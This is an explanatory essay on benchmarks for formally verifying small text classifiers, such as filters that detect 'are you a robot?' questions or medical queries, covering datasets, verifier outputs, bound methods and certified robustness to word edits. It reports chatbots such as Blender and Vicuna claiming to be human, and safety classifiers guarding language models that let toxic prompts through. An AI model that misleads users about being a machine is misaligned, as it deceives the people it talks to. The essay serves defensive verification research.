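# Building benchmarks for the formal verification of natural-language models

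## What a verification benchmark for a language model contains

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a stated set. Programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems that every verifier has to attempt. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, which concerns a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. Much of the later work has dealt with images, and work on language came late. A network that sorts short texts into two classes can be small enough for a verifier to handle, but it is hard to decide which inputs a proof about language should cover, and to know enough about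 those inputs for the proof to be meaningful.

*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi et al., 2023), which presents a tool of the same name for generating such benchmarks, starts from a chatbot that must identify itself as a machine whenever a user asks, as proposed laws would require. A filter inside the chatbot has to recognise the question however it is worded, for example as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?" The filter has two parts. An embedding function, which is a large pretrained language model, turns the sentence into a vector of numbers (384 of them in ANTONIO) called its embedding. A much smaller network, the classifier, then sorts the embedding into one of two classes, depending on whether the user is asking about the chatbot's identity.

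Casadio and colleagues verify only the classifier because the language model that produces the embeddings is too large. BERT, one such model, has around 110 million trainable parameters in its base version, while by their account the best verifier of 2023 could handle a few hundred thousand nodes. The proof therefore starts from the vector and doesn't cover how the sentence was turned into it, which causes most of the problems described below.

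### From a list of sentences to a region

The usual way to judge the filter is to run it on labelled sentences and count the correct answers. A two-layer classifier trained on R-U-A-Robot, a collection of 6,800 such sentences, reached an average accuracy of 93%, but that figure covers only a finite list. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) object that the input space is effectively infinite, and that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs or on inputs chosen by an attacker. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the filters that guard large language models. When testers fail to break a filter, they have ruled out only the attacks they tried.

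Verification replaces the list with a region of the vector space, which contains infinitely many vectors. Write $N$ for the classifier, $R$ for the region and $c$ for the class that the region is supposed to have. The classifier returns one score per class, and $N_c(x)$ is its score for class $c$ on the vector $x$. Then $N$ is robust on $R$ if it assigns $c$ to every $x$ in $R$:

$$\forall x \in R,\ \forall j \neq c:\quad N_c(x) > N_j(x)$$

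Some definitions of robustness limit how much the output may change when the input changes slightly. A definition based on classes suits a filter better, because the chatbot acts on the class.

The formula is a claim about a network and a set of vectors, not about sentences. It can be true even if the filter is useless, for instance if no question a user would type has an embedding in $R$.

### Instances and verdicts

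Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the standard terms in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the field's annual contest. An instance is one verification problem, made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The property consists of an input region and a condition on the output. A benchmark is a set of related instances. For the chatbot, a benchmark might consist of one classifier, a few hundred regions drawn around different ways of asking the question, and a time limit in seconds for each region.

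A verifier's run on an instance has three possible outcomes. The verifier proves the property if it shows that the region contains no counterexample, meaning a vector that the network misclassifies. It refutes the property if it finds one. Otherwise the instance stays undecided, because the verifier ran out of time or its method was too coarse.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. Every method in the survey by Liu and colleagues is sound, and many give up completeness for speed. Some incomplete methods compute a set of possible outputs that is too large, find that it extends beyond the permitted outputs, and report a violation even though the property may hold. Here "refuted" always means that someone can produce a vector that violates the property.

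A refutation is much easier to check than a proof. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network once on the vector. A proof has to show that no vector in the region is a counterexample. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the running time of every known method explodes in the worst case. They also note that soundness is limited because most verifiers reason about real numbers, while computers run networks in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have constructed floating-point counterexamples to properties that a verifier had "proved".

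The files that hold an instance have one feature that confuses almost everyone at first. The network sits in one file, in a format called ONNX, and the property in another, in a format called VNN-LIB. The property file describes a counterexample. For a filter whose output `Y0` is the score for "asks about identity" and `Y1` the score for "asks something else", it might look like this, in the style of the example that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) print in *VNN-LIB 2.0*:

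```
; the vector lies in the region
(assert (and (<= 0.10 X0) (<= X0 0.14)))
(assert (and (<= -0.32 X1) (<= X1 -0.25)))
...
; the wrong class scores at least as high as the right one
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The verifier looks for numbers that make all these lines true together. If none exist, it reports "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and the property is proved. If it reports "sat", it has found a vector in the region that the filter gets wrong. "Unsat" means the property holds because the file states the property's negation. The property has the form "for all $x$, if $x$ is in the region then the output is right", but the first version of VNN-LIB can express only "is there an $x$ such that". The person who writes the file therefore has to negate the property by hand, and a mistake in the negation makes the verifier check a different property.

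### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Most current verifiers work by computing bounds. For a classifier, the useful quantity to bound is the margin $N_c(x) - N_j(x)$, the lead of the right class over a wrong one. A verifier proves the property by showing that the margin stays above zero over the whole region. If its lower bound is negative, the problem stays unknown until the verifier refines the bound or finds a counterexample (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025).

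The simplest way to get a bound is interval arithmetic. A small network in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) shows how it works and where it fails. The network has two inputs, $x$ between 4 and 6 and $y$ between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes $2x+3y$ and another computes $x+y$. Each result passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the ReLUs, the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic works layer by layer, using the extremes of each neuron's inputs to bound its value. The neuron $2x+3y$ lies between 11 and 27, and $x+y$ between 5 and 11. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The output then lies between $11-11=0$ and $27-5=22$. Since the upper bound of 22 is more than 20,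 the instance is undecided.

The value 22 can never occur because it needs both $2x+3y=27$, which forces $x=6$ and $y=5$, and $x+y=5$, which forces $x=4$ and $y=1$. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two neurons sharing the same inputs. For a single linear layer, each neuron's bounds are exact. The lower bound uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight, and the upper bound does the reverse. The bounds get looser over successive layers. In a worked example in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), interval arithmetic gives an output range from −56 to 32, while the true range is −33 to 18.89.

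Linear bounds keep the information that intervals lose by carrying expressions instead of numbers. In the small network the output is $(2x+3y)-(x+y)=x+2y$, which lies between 6 and 16, and this proves the property. The expression is exact only because both ReLUs always receive positive inputs. When a ReLU's input $z$ can have either sign, no single linear expression fits the function, which bends at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual choice. If $z$ lies between −2 and 4, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends, which gives $\tfrac{2}{3}(z+2)$, and the lower line is $\alpha z$ for some slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $z=0$ the true output is 0, but the two lines allow anything up to 4/3, and an interval would allow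 anything up to 4. Methods differ mainly in how much computation they use to choose these lines. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), intervals are fastest and loosest, DeepPoly substitutes linear bounds back through the network in one pass, and α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes by gradient descent, which is slower but gives tighter bounds.

Branch-and-bound search reduces the remaining slack by splitting the problem into parts, bounding each part separately, and splitting again wherever a part is still undecided. In the small network, splitting the range of $y$ at 3 is enough. Plain interval arithmetic, which failed on the whole region, then gives an output between 2 and 16 for the lower half and between 6 and 20 for the upper half, so no output exceeds 20. Modern verifiers often split at a neuron, with one case for $z \le 0$, where the ReLU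 outputs zero, and one for $z \ge 0$, where it outputs $z$. The ReLU has no bend within either case, so that neuron no longer adds error. Once every bend is gone, only linear constraints remain, which an exact solver can decide, so the search can recover completeness. However, thirty neurons with bends can produce over a billion combinations in the worst case, and the choice of which neuron to split next strongly affects a verifier's speed.

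A verdict depends on the input region as well as the network. In a wider region, more ReLUs can be either active or inactive, and the verifier's bounds are looser. An "undecided" result may therefore reflect a large region or a short time limit, even when the network satisfies the property.

### Why the recipe for images fails on text

In image recognition the region is usually an ε-cube: all vectors that differ from a given image by at most a small number ε in each coordinate, which is to say in each pixel value. The builder draws one around each picture in a dataset, and the verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same throughout. This makes sense because nearly every vector close to a picture of a cat is itself a picture of a cat, perhaps slightly grainy. (Strictly speaking, digital images are discrete too, since a pixel takes only a limited number of values. But the steps are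 so fine that any vector in the cube lies next to one that a camera could have produced.)

Unlike images, sentences do not lie on a regular grid. Even the most similar sentences differ by at least a character, and the embedding function may map them to points some distance apart, with no other sentence in between. Casadio and colleagues write in *ANTONIO* that copying the method from images gives a result that is "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". At the values of ε for which a verifier can complete its proof, the cube around a sentence's embedding is unlikely to contain any other sentence. The proof then gives no more assurance than testing that one sentence, and it takes far more computation.

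Researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap. *Vehicle* (2024), a paper on the specification language of that name, uses the term for any program in which a network handles numbers that stand for something else. Cordeiro and colleagues give a minimal example in which a form has a field that can be Yes or No, and the program encodes these as 0.0 and 1.0. Verifying only the two permitted values takes a lot of computation when there are many such fields, so people usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier then also has to prove the property for values such as 0.97, which no form can contain.

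*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper that develops ANTONIO into a general method, addresses two forms that the gap takes for text. The first is that most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, even though every sentence has an embedding. The embedding function therefore can't be inverted, and it is very hard for a person to find out what a region contains. The second is that a region can contain embeddings of sentences with a different meaning. For example, one of the language model Vicuna's rephrasings of "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" is "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence's embedding falls inside the region, a verifier that proves the region robust also proves that the filter misclassifies the sentence.

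Refutations are also hard to interpret when the verifier works on internal vectors instead of text. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the internal vectors that three classifiers produce for 10,000 prompts known to be toxic, and checked whether each classifier would flag everything in the boxes. Every configuration came back "sat", meaning that the verifier had found a point the classifier would not flag. They could not say which prompts would slip through, because the counterexample is one compressed vector and no procedure turns it back into text. They were also concerned that the counterexamples lay in the empty space between prompts, so they ran the original toxic prompts through the classifiers and found several with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds for flagging. This showed that the classifiers also fail on real prompts, but because the boxes contain those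 prompts, ordinary testing was enough to refute the property.

### What can be known about a test case

People who build these benchmarks often say they want test cases with known properties. The phrase covers three kinds of knowledge, and having one does not guarantee the others.

The label of a sentence is known if somebody can say with confidence which class it belongs to. This is usually true of sentences that people have collected and labelled. For generated sentences, it depends on an assumption about how they were generated. "Are you a robt?" plainly still asks whether the listener is a robot, but Vicuna's rephrasing above changed the label with nothing to indicate the change.

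A region's geometry is known when its builder can state exactly which vectors belong to it. A box defined by lower and upper bounds on each coordinate is ideal because it is easy to compute its width and volume and to check whether a given embedding lies inside. An ε-cube around a sentence's embedding has known geometry, but that isn't enough to determine whether it contains the embedding of a second sentence.

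The correct verdict on an instance is the hardest of the three to obtain. It depends on both the network and the region, so perfect labels and exact boxes are not enough to establish it. If the network misclassifies a sentence whose embedding lies in the box, the property is false. If the network classifies all the known sentences correctly, the verdict is still open, because the box contains infinitely many other vectors, and the verifier's task is to settle it. Ladner and colleagues state that the correct verdict is generally not known before a competition, and that when two verifiers disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. An unsound verifier that wrongly reports "unsat" can therefore score points unless a rival finds the counterexample it missed.

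## Choosing the safety question and the data

A region takes its label from the sentences inside it, so the choice of dataset determines what a proof will be about. A proof is worth the computation when a single missed sentence can hurt somebody or break a law. Misclassifying the sentiment of a film review does little harm, and ordinary testing is enough there. The labels also have to stay correct when sentences are reworded, because the builder will give a sentence and its variants the same label without reading them all.

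Not every task meets that last condition. SNLI, a popular collection of sentence pairs, records whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing "good" with "best" in one of the sentences can change the answer, because a good restaurant need not be the best in town. A question like "Are you a robot?" meets the condition more reliably, since most ways of rewording it don't change the speaker's intention.

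### What earlier work verified

*NLP Verification*, by Casadio and colleagues, lists eleven datasets from previous papers on verifying language models. Six concern sentiment: IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes, Yelp, Amazon reviews, and two versions of SST. SNLI and the similar MNLI test inference. AG News sorts news items by topic, and CogComp QC sorts questions by type. The eleventh, Toxic Comment, is the only one Casadio and colleagues count as safety-critical, and only one group had used it. The other papers give no detailed reason for their choice. Casadio and colleagues suppose that researchers chose these datasets because they were already widely used in language research.

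Film reviews are a reasonable choice for a paper about a new way of computing bounds, because the tightness of a bound can be judged whatever the sentences are about, and familiar data makes comparison easier. But a proof that a classifier handles film reviews correctly meets no safety need, whereas ACAS Xu concerned aircraft collisions. Casadio and colleagues therefore used two datasets that no one had used for verification. Both later supplied data for safeNLP, the language benchmark in VNN-COMP.

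### R-U-A-Robot

In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) wanted chatbots to detect when a user asks whether they are human. In January 2021 they tested existing systems with 100 phrasings of the question. Amazon Alexa confirmed that it was a machine 15 times and Google Assistant 35 times. Most of Alexa's other replies amounted to "I don't know". Blender, a research chatbot trained on human conversations, claimed to be human 70 times.

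Casadio and colleagues also had a 2018 California bill in mind. By their account, it barred bots from misleading people about their artificial identity in commercial transactions or to influence a vote, and critics were already calling it badly written or hard to enforce. They conclude from legislation of this kind that, in theory, the part of the chatbot that recognises the question must be 100% accurate. A ban on misleading people in two kinds of dealings doesn't obviously imply so strict a requirement, and a bot can also mislead someone who never asks. The dataset therefore tests a sensible rule that the law suggested, not compliance with the law itself. The description of the bill dates from 2021, so it does not establish what a chatbot's owner has to disclose today.

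The labels on the dataset's 6,800 queries depend more on the right reply than on the query's literal topic. A query is positive if the system clearly should reply that it is not human (2,720 queries), negative if that reply would be out of place (3,400), and ambiguous if it is unclear whether that reply fits (680). "Do you have feelings?" is negative because "I am a chatbot" would not be a sufficient answer.

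All the positive queries come from a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for assembling sentences from interchangeable parts. In Gros and colleagues' toy version, one rule has two openings, "are you a" and "am i talking to a", and another has six endings, including "robot" and "real person", which makes twelve possible questions. The full grammar has over 150 rules for positive queries and can produce more than 100,000 strings, though after the first several thousand, most new strings differ from an earlier one only by a misspelling or another small edit. Gros and colleagues wrote the first version by hand, then extended it using about 390 suggestions from a survey of 34 people.

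This makes labelling much easier for a benchmark builder, because someone labels each rule only once and every sentence the rule generates inherits that label.

Negative queries needed more variety, since a classifier could otherwise succeed by detecting the word "robot". Gros and colleagues drew 680 at random from three existing collections of conversations and online posts. From the same collections, they chose another 1,360 for their word overlap with positive queries, such as "yes, I am a people person. Do you?" Other hard cases, like "do you like robots?", use the vocabulary of the question without asking it.

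How to label a query is partly a matter of judgement. The labelling guide distinguishes more than 35 categories, one person did most of the reviewing, and Gros and colleagues concede that others could reasonably disagree. When they asked survey participants for queries with a particular label, about 40% of the responses did not fit that label under the guide.

The grammar also covers less of the language than its output suggests. Gros and colleagues collected 370 new queries from 31 crowdworkers and used them to test a recogniser that accepts only what the grammar can generate, plus a few small heuristics. It recognised 47.6% of the positive queries. A BERT classifier trained on the dataset did far better, but its accuracy fell from 95.5% on the ordinary test set to 89.5% on the new queries. The survey had asked for creative and difficult examples, so typical users' queries may be easier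 to classify. Still, a benchmark that draws its regions around the dataset's sentences starts from the phrasings the grammar's writers thought of or gathered.

### The medical safety dataset

The second dataset comes from Abercrombie and Rieser's *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (2022). They cite a chatbot that was asked about mixing Xanax with alcohol and replied, "Xanax is a benzodiazepine, so yes, you can mix it with alcohol." The combination can be disastrous. A system that recognises medical questions could decline to answer them, or at least answer with care.

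Abercrombie and Rieser collected post titles from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where many health professionals take part, and kept the 1,417 that were questions. An advanced nurse practitioner from the Scottish health service graded these as non-serious, serious or critical, using a scheme adapted from the World Economic Forum's risk levels for medical chatbots. Abercrombie and Rieser took another 1,500 queries from random parts of Reddit and labelled them non-medical because of where they came from, so any health question among them would be mislabelled.

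Casadio and colleagues write that "expert medical practitioners" labelled the medical queries, but only one expert did, a nurse, so nobody knows how far two experts would have agreed. The nearest evidence comes from a subset in which three crowdworkers also labelled each query. Abercrombie and Rieser measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha between the nurse's labels and the crowdworkers' combined labels was 0.86 for whether a query was medical, but only 0.58 for how serious it was.

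The two datasets test a classifier in different ways. R-U-A-Robot contains thousands of ways to ask nearly the same question, while the medical queries cover many topics, including moles, headaches and contagion. The medical queries are also only a stand-in for what people type to a chatbot. The titles average 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), against about five for a typical message to a conversational system, and Abercrombie and Rieser expect real users to ask more urgent first-aid questions.

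### What the merged labels hide

Casadio and colleagues reduced both datasets to two classes.

| Dataset | Positive class after merging | Negative class |
|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | 2,720 positive and 680 ambiguous queries | 3,400 negative queries |
| Medical safety | 1,417 medical queries of every risk level | 1,500 non-medical queries |

They count ambiguous queries as positive on the principle of "better be safe than sorry", reasoning that an unneeded disclosure does less harm than a missing one. Merging the classes hides false alarms. For example, "You are a nice person" is ambiguous in the original labels, so a proof that the filter will answer it with a disclosure now counts as a success. The merger also puts the class boundary in an odd place. "Are you a nice robot?" was ambiguous and becomes positive, while "are you a boy robot or a girl robot?" stays negative, although in both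 cases the user seems to know what they are talking to. If a verifier finds a counterexample near that boundary, the cause may be a debatable rule in the labelling guide as much as a fault in the network.

Ambiguous queries make up a fifth of the merged class, enough to make a single overall percentage hard to interpret. Suppose each positive query has one region and a verifier proves 80% of the regions. If the failures are all ambiguous queries, the filter is proved on every clear question, but if they are all clear questions, it lacks a proof for a quarter of the clear questions. Reporting the proved share separately for each original label would distinguish these cases without any extra verification.

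Merging the risk levels in the medical data hides how urgent a query is. Casadio and colleagues merged them because serious and critical queries are so scarce, and the original experiments support that decision. Abercrombie and Rieser trained a classifier on all four labels and published a table of its predictions, whose total matches that of their five test runs combined. Of the 697 medical queries in the table, 75 were serious and 15 critical, but the classifier never predicted either label. It classified "Feeling I might faint at any moment, dizzyness, lightheadedness" as non-serious, though the nurse had marked it critical.

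After merging, that prediction no longer counts as a mistake. Of the 90 serious or critical queries, the classifier called 89 non-serious and one non-medical, so it gets 89 right on the two-class task. The merged label is also the one on which the crowd and the nurse agreed well. Merging is a sound choice for a filter that declines every medical question. But Abercrombie and Rieser point out that a developer may want a system to offer information in a critical situation. In that case, a proof of robustness guarantees that a person about to faint gets the same refusal as the person in the dataset who asks whether hot dogs are worse for you than cocaine. The two queries also count equally in the share of regions proved.

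### Proving only the positive class

Casadio and colleagues require proofs only for the positive class. Medical queries have something in common, as do questions about being a robot, but the negative class is everything else, so a region around it would have no meaning that its builder could state. Proofs for the positive class also rule out the more serious kind of error within the proved regions. If the filter misses a question about identity, the chatbot may deceive someone, whereas a false alarm is merely annoying.

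However, a classifier that answers "positive" to every input would pass every instance in such a benchmark, and training can push a network towards this behaviour. Casadio and colleagues trained one R-U-A-Robot filter, built on a large encoder, to withstand attacks within the positive regions. On the test set it flagged 99.8% of the positive queries (its recall), but only 60% of the queries it flagged were positive (its precision). Since the test set is evenly split, it must also have flagged about two-thirds of the negative queries. (A footnote in the paper swaps the definitions of recall and precision, but the discussion uses them in the usual sense.) A proof rate for the positive class therefore means little unless the network's precision is reported with it.

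Which error is harmless also depends on what the filter is for. If a developer verifies regions of supposedly safe sentences to let those sentences through, a dangerous sentence whose embedding falls in one of those regions is certain to pass.

### A small filter on a frozen encoder

In both tasks the verifier checks only the small classifier inside the filter. The encoder computes the embeddings, and its weights stay frozen while the builder trains the classifier. When the classifier returns "positive", the chatbot gives a fixed response.

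One could ask the chatbot to do the filtering itself. Casadio and colleagues tried this with Vicuna-13b, instructing it to reply "I am a large language model" whenever a user asked about its nature. It gave that reply to 58% of the queries that did ask, and only about half of the replies it gave were to such queries. It also claimed to be human at least five times. A trained classifier on a small encoder found 91% of the queries about the chatbot's nature, with a precision of 96%. The comparison is rough because Casadio and colleagues excluded the around 40% of Vicuna's answers that were empty. Vicuna-13b is also weak by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

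A better argument for the separate filter is its size. The encoder in the main experiments has 22 million parameters, while the classifier has about 4,200. The classifier takes 30 numbers as input, passes them through a layer of 128 neurons and returns two scores. Verifiers can easily handle a network that small, but attempts to verify whole transformers, such as the encoder, have been limited to much smaller models or weaker guarantees.

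The proof covers only about 0.02% of the system's parameters. The verified part begins after the encoder's output has been compressed from 384 numbers to 30. If a typing error makes the encoder map a question to a vector outside every proved region, the proof does not apply to that question, even if its meaning is obvious to a human reader. The filter also classifies one message at a time, although Gros and colleagues labelled many queries ambiguous because their meaning depends on the rest of the conversation.

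The proof also covers only the class score. Another part of the system has to turn "positive" into a reply that the user understands, and it can fail even when the question is recognised. Alexa confirmed that it was a machine 15 times, but Gros and colleagues judged 13 of those replies unclear. Alexa had said that it liked to imagine itself as something like an aurora borealis.

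## Listing the allowed word changes and checking them all

One way to specify a text classifier's robustness is to list the edits a person may make to a sentence, such as replacing "movie" with "film", and require the right label after every permitted combination. Researchers developed this approach between 2019 and 2021 on film reviews, news items and sentence pairs like those in SNLI. None of these is a safety task, but the method has one clear advantage over an ε-cube, which is that the property concerns actual sentences that anyone can read.

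Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, state the property for word substitutions. Each word $x_i$ of a sentence $x$ has a set $S(x,i)$ of permitted words, including $x_i$ itself. If $y$ is the right label and $F$ the classifier, then

$$F(\tilde{x}) = y \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \text{ with } \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for all } i.$$

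The set of sentences is finite, so in principle a computer can check the property by running the classifier on each one, but the number of combinations grows too fast for this to be practical. If each word in a ten-word sentence has eight synonyms, there are nine choices in every position and $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible sentences. IMDB film reviews can be hundreds of words long, and the median review has $10^{31}$ permitted versions under the lists that Jia and colleagues use.

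Limiting the number of edits makes the set much smaller. If at most two of the ten words may change, there is one unedited sentence, $10 \times 8 = 80$ sentences with one substitution, and $45 \times 64 = 2{,}880$ with two, because there are 45 ways to choose two positions. A computer can easily check all 2,961. But the property is weaker, since it doesn't cover sentences with three changed words, however natural they are.

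### Boxes around word lists

Jia and colleagues wanted to allow a change to every word at once, so they had to cover the set without listing it. Their networks represent each word $w$ by a vector $\phi(w)$. For each position $i$ in the sentence and each coordinate $j$, they take the lowest and highest value over the permitted words:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j.$$

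If "movie" has the value 0.10 in some coordinate and "film" has 0.15, the interval for that coordinate is [0.10, 0.15]. The intervals for one word form a box, and interval arithmetic carries the boxes through the network layer by layer, as in the earlier example with two neurons. Every permitted sentence lies inside the boxes, so if the final bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, the proof covers all $10^{31}$ versions of the review.

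The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and for which the bounds prove the property. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true share of robust examples because the bounds can be loose. Jia and colleagues got an upper limit by running a genetic attack, a search program that keeps a population of edited reviews and repeatedly alters and combines them to cause a mistake.

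On IMDB, they tested a convolutional network, which processes a few neighbouring words at a time. After ordinary training, its certified accuracy was 0.1% and its accuracy under attack was 7.9%. They then trained a network of the same design to keep its worst-case bound low. Certified accuracy rose to 74.2% and accuracy under attack to 75.0%, so the true worst-case accuracy must lie between those two figures, but accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, where they allowed edits to only one of the two sentences, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

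### Where the bounds lose precision

The first loss comes from the shape of the box. Suppose two interchangeable words have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the next neuron adds the coordinates. Both words give 1, but the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the neuron's interval runs from 0 to 2. Jia and colleagues reduced this loss by adding a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before they draw the box, so that training can move synonyms into positions that a box fits well. Certified accuracy on their development data was 72.5% when they drew the boxes after this layer, and at most 52.2% when they drew them before it or left the layer out.

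Interval bounds lose more precision at each later layer. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, updating a vector called its state, so it has a long chain of such steps. Its certified accuracy on IMDB was 63.0%, compared with 74.2% for the convolutional network. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no certified score for interval bounds on BERT, a much deeper model, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use.

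A serious obstacle for the filters in the ANTONIO work is that changing a single word can move every coordinate of the sentence's embedding. Boxes around words would therefore have to pass through the encoder before reaching the small classifier.

A different loss appears when the property limits the number of edits. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allows up to $\delta$ substitutions. In some experiments these are synonyms from a paraphrase database, filtered by part of speech. In others they are typing errors that replace a character with its neighbour on an American keyboard. Boxes around every position would admit sentences in which all the words have changed, which is far more changes than the property permits.

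Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape called a simplex. Let $x_0$ be the vectors of the original sentence laid end to end, and let $p^{(m)}$ be the same for the sentence with the $m$-th single edit. The corners of the simplex are $x_0$ and the points

$$x_0 + \delta\,(p^{(m)} - x_0).$$

For $\delta = 2$, each of these corners lies twice as far from the original as the sentence with that single edit. A sentence with two edits in different positions lies halfway between the two corresponding corners, so it is inside the shape. To bound the first layer, Huang and colleagues pass every corner through it and take the lowest and highest result for each neuron. For later layers, they use ordinary intervals.

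The exaggerated corners don't correspond to any sentence, and they can be far apart if synonyms have distant vectors. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this distance by switching to "counter-fitted" word vectors, which an earlier group had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The share of examples they could verify rose by up to 33.2% for an ordinarily trained network with one substitution allowed.

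### Deletions and other changes of length

Substitutions leave every other word in its place. Deletions don't, and they also raise a question about the label, because removing "not" may reverse the meaning of a sentence. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions*, therefore require something weaker than a fixed label. If the network predicts $\hat{y}$ for the full text $x$, then for every shortened text $x'$,

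$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') \le P(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

Deleting part of the evidence must not make the network more confident, but networks often violate this requirement. One network was 86.4% confident that "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" implies "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". Deleting some words from the first sentence raised its confidence to 91.9%.

Welbl and colleagues verified this property for a small attention-based network on SNLI and MNLI, allowing any words to be deleted from the first sentence of each pair. For a single deletion, they compute the new attention weights exactly at each position, take the lowest and highest values over all positions, and continue the computation with those intervals. They extend these bounds to several deletions. They could verify 2.8% of the SNLI test set with ordinary training and 18.4% with training against the bounds. On MNLI, they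 could verify 17.4% with training against the bounds, but ordinary accuracy fell from 60% to 45%.

These low numbers are mainly due to real violations of the property, not loose bounds. On SNLI, the bound-trained network classified 75.5% of the test set correctly. A heuristic search found violations for most of these examples, leaving only 19.3% of the test set both correctly classified and free of known violations.

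*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) describes a more general method. Its tool, ARC, accepts edits written as small programs, in a language the same three researchers introduced in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). Each program has a rule for matching a piece of text and a rule for replacing it, and the user sets how many times each program may apply. One program might delete "to" or "the", and another might replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". The property requires the model to give the same label for every combination of edits within these limits.

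ARC keeps a box of possible LSTM states for each combination of words processed and edits used. One fixed box per position wouldn't work, because a deletion can make the third word of a sentence the second. Sentences with the same beginning share the computation for it. When two routes lead to the same combination, ARC merges their boxes, which loses precision. If one route gives states between 1 and 2 and another gives states between 10 and 12, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12, even though neither route can produce a state between 2 and 10.

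Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs with ARC on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. With up to two deletions of minor words and two synonyms, certified accuracy was 72.5%. With two duplicated words and two synonyms, it was 55.4%. They then raised both limits to five for the network trained for duplications and synonyms. Some sentences had about ten billion permitted versions, but ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set. Certifying the whole set took under four minutes on average.

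### What exhaustive checking adds

When the permitted set is small enough, a program can run every sentence in it through the network. This gives an exact answer for those sentences without using bounds. Huang and colleagues did this for up to three edits in most of the experiments they tabulate. On SST, the largest set held 5,136 sentences for three synonyms and 1,436,026 for three typing errors. On AG News they stopped at two typing errors, which produced up to 260,282 versions of one text. Welbl and colleagues could check all deletions only for texts of up to 12 tokens, which have at most $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ shortened versions.

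The exhaustive results exposed errors in both directions. Attacks can make a network look much safer than it is. Huang and colleagues trained one network on typing errors found by an attack called HotFlip. Its accuracy under HotFlip was 74.9%, but exhaustive checking showed that it withstood every combination of up to three errors on only 25.8% of the test set. For one network, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flipped the prediction from negative to positive, and HotFlip had missed this change.

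Bounds can also greatly understate a network's robustness. In the ARC experiments, an ordinarily trained LSTM had a certified accuracy of 4.6% for deletions and synonyms, but an exhaustively checked accuracy of 68.9%. Zhang and colleagues also tested a network trained by ASCC, a method that aims at robustness without proofs. ARC could certify none of its IMDB results for two synonyms, yet its exhaustive accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 78.2% for the network trained with ARC. Welbl and colleagues found a similar reversal on their short texts. The network trained on examples from a search was robust on 31.9% of the texts and certified on 5.1%, while the one trained against the bounds was robust on 20.7% and certified on 19.3%. In both comparisons, choosing by certified accuracy alone would have selected the less robust network.

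A benchmark builder can use enumeration to disprove the property on any region that contains the embedding of a misclassified sentence. But if the network classifies every permitted sentence correctly, the property may still fail on the region.

Enumeration also tests real sentences, so it can run them through the encoder and the classifier together, an advantage these papers had no reason to stress. Running all 2,961 versions of a ten-word question takes little compute, even with a 22-million-parameter encoder, and the result covers every step from text to label. For a short question and a tight limit on edits, this is better assurance than a proof about the classifier alone. A verifier becomes worth using when there are too many versions to run, or when the region also covers rewordings that nobody listed.

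### Whether listed synonyms keep the label

The results of this check depend on the edit list. If an allowed substitution changes the correct label, a network that answers correctly fails the property, and a network that misses the change can pass.

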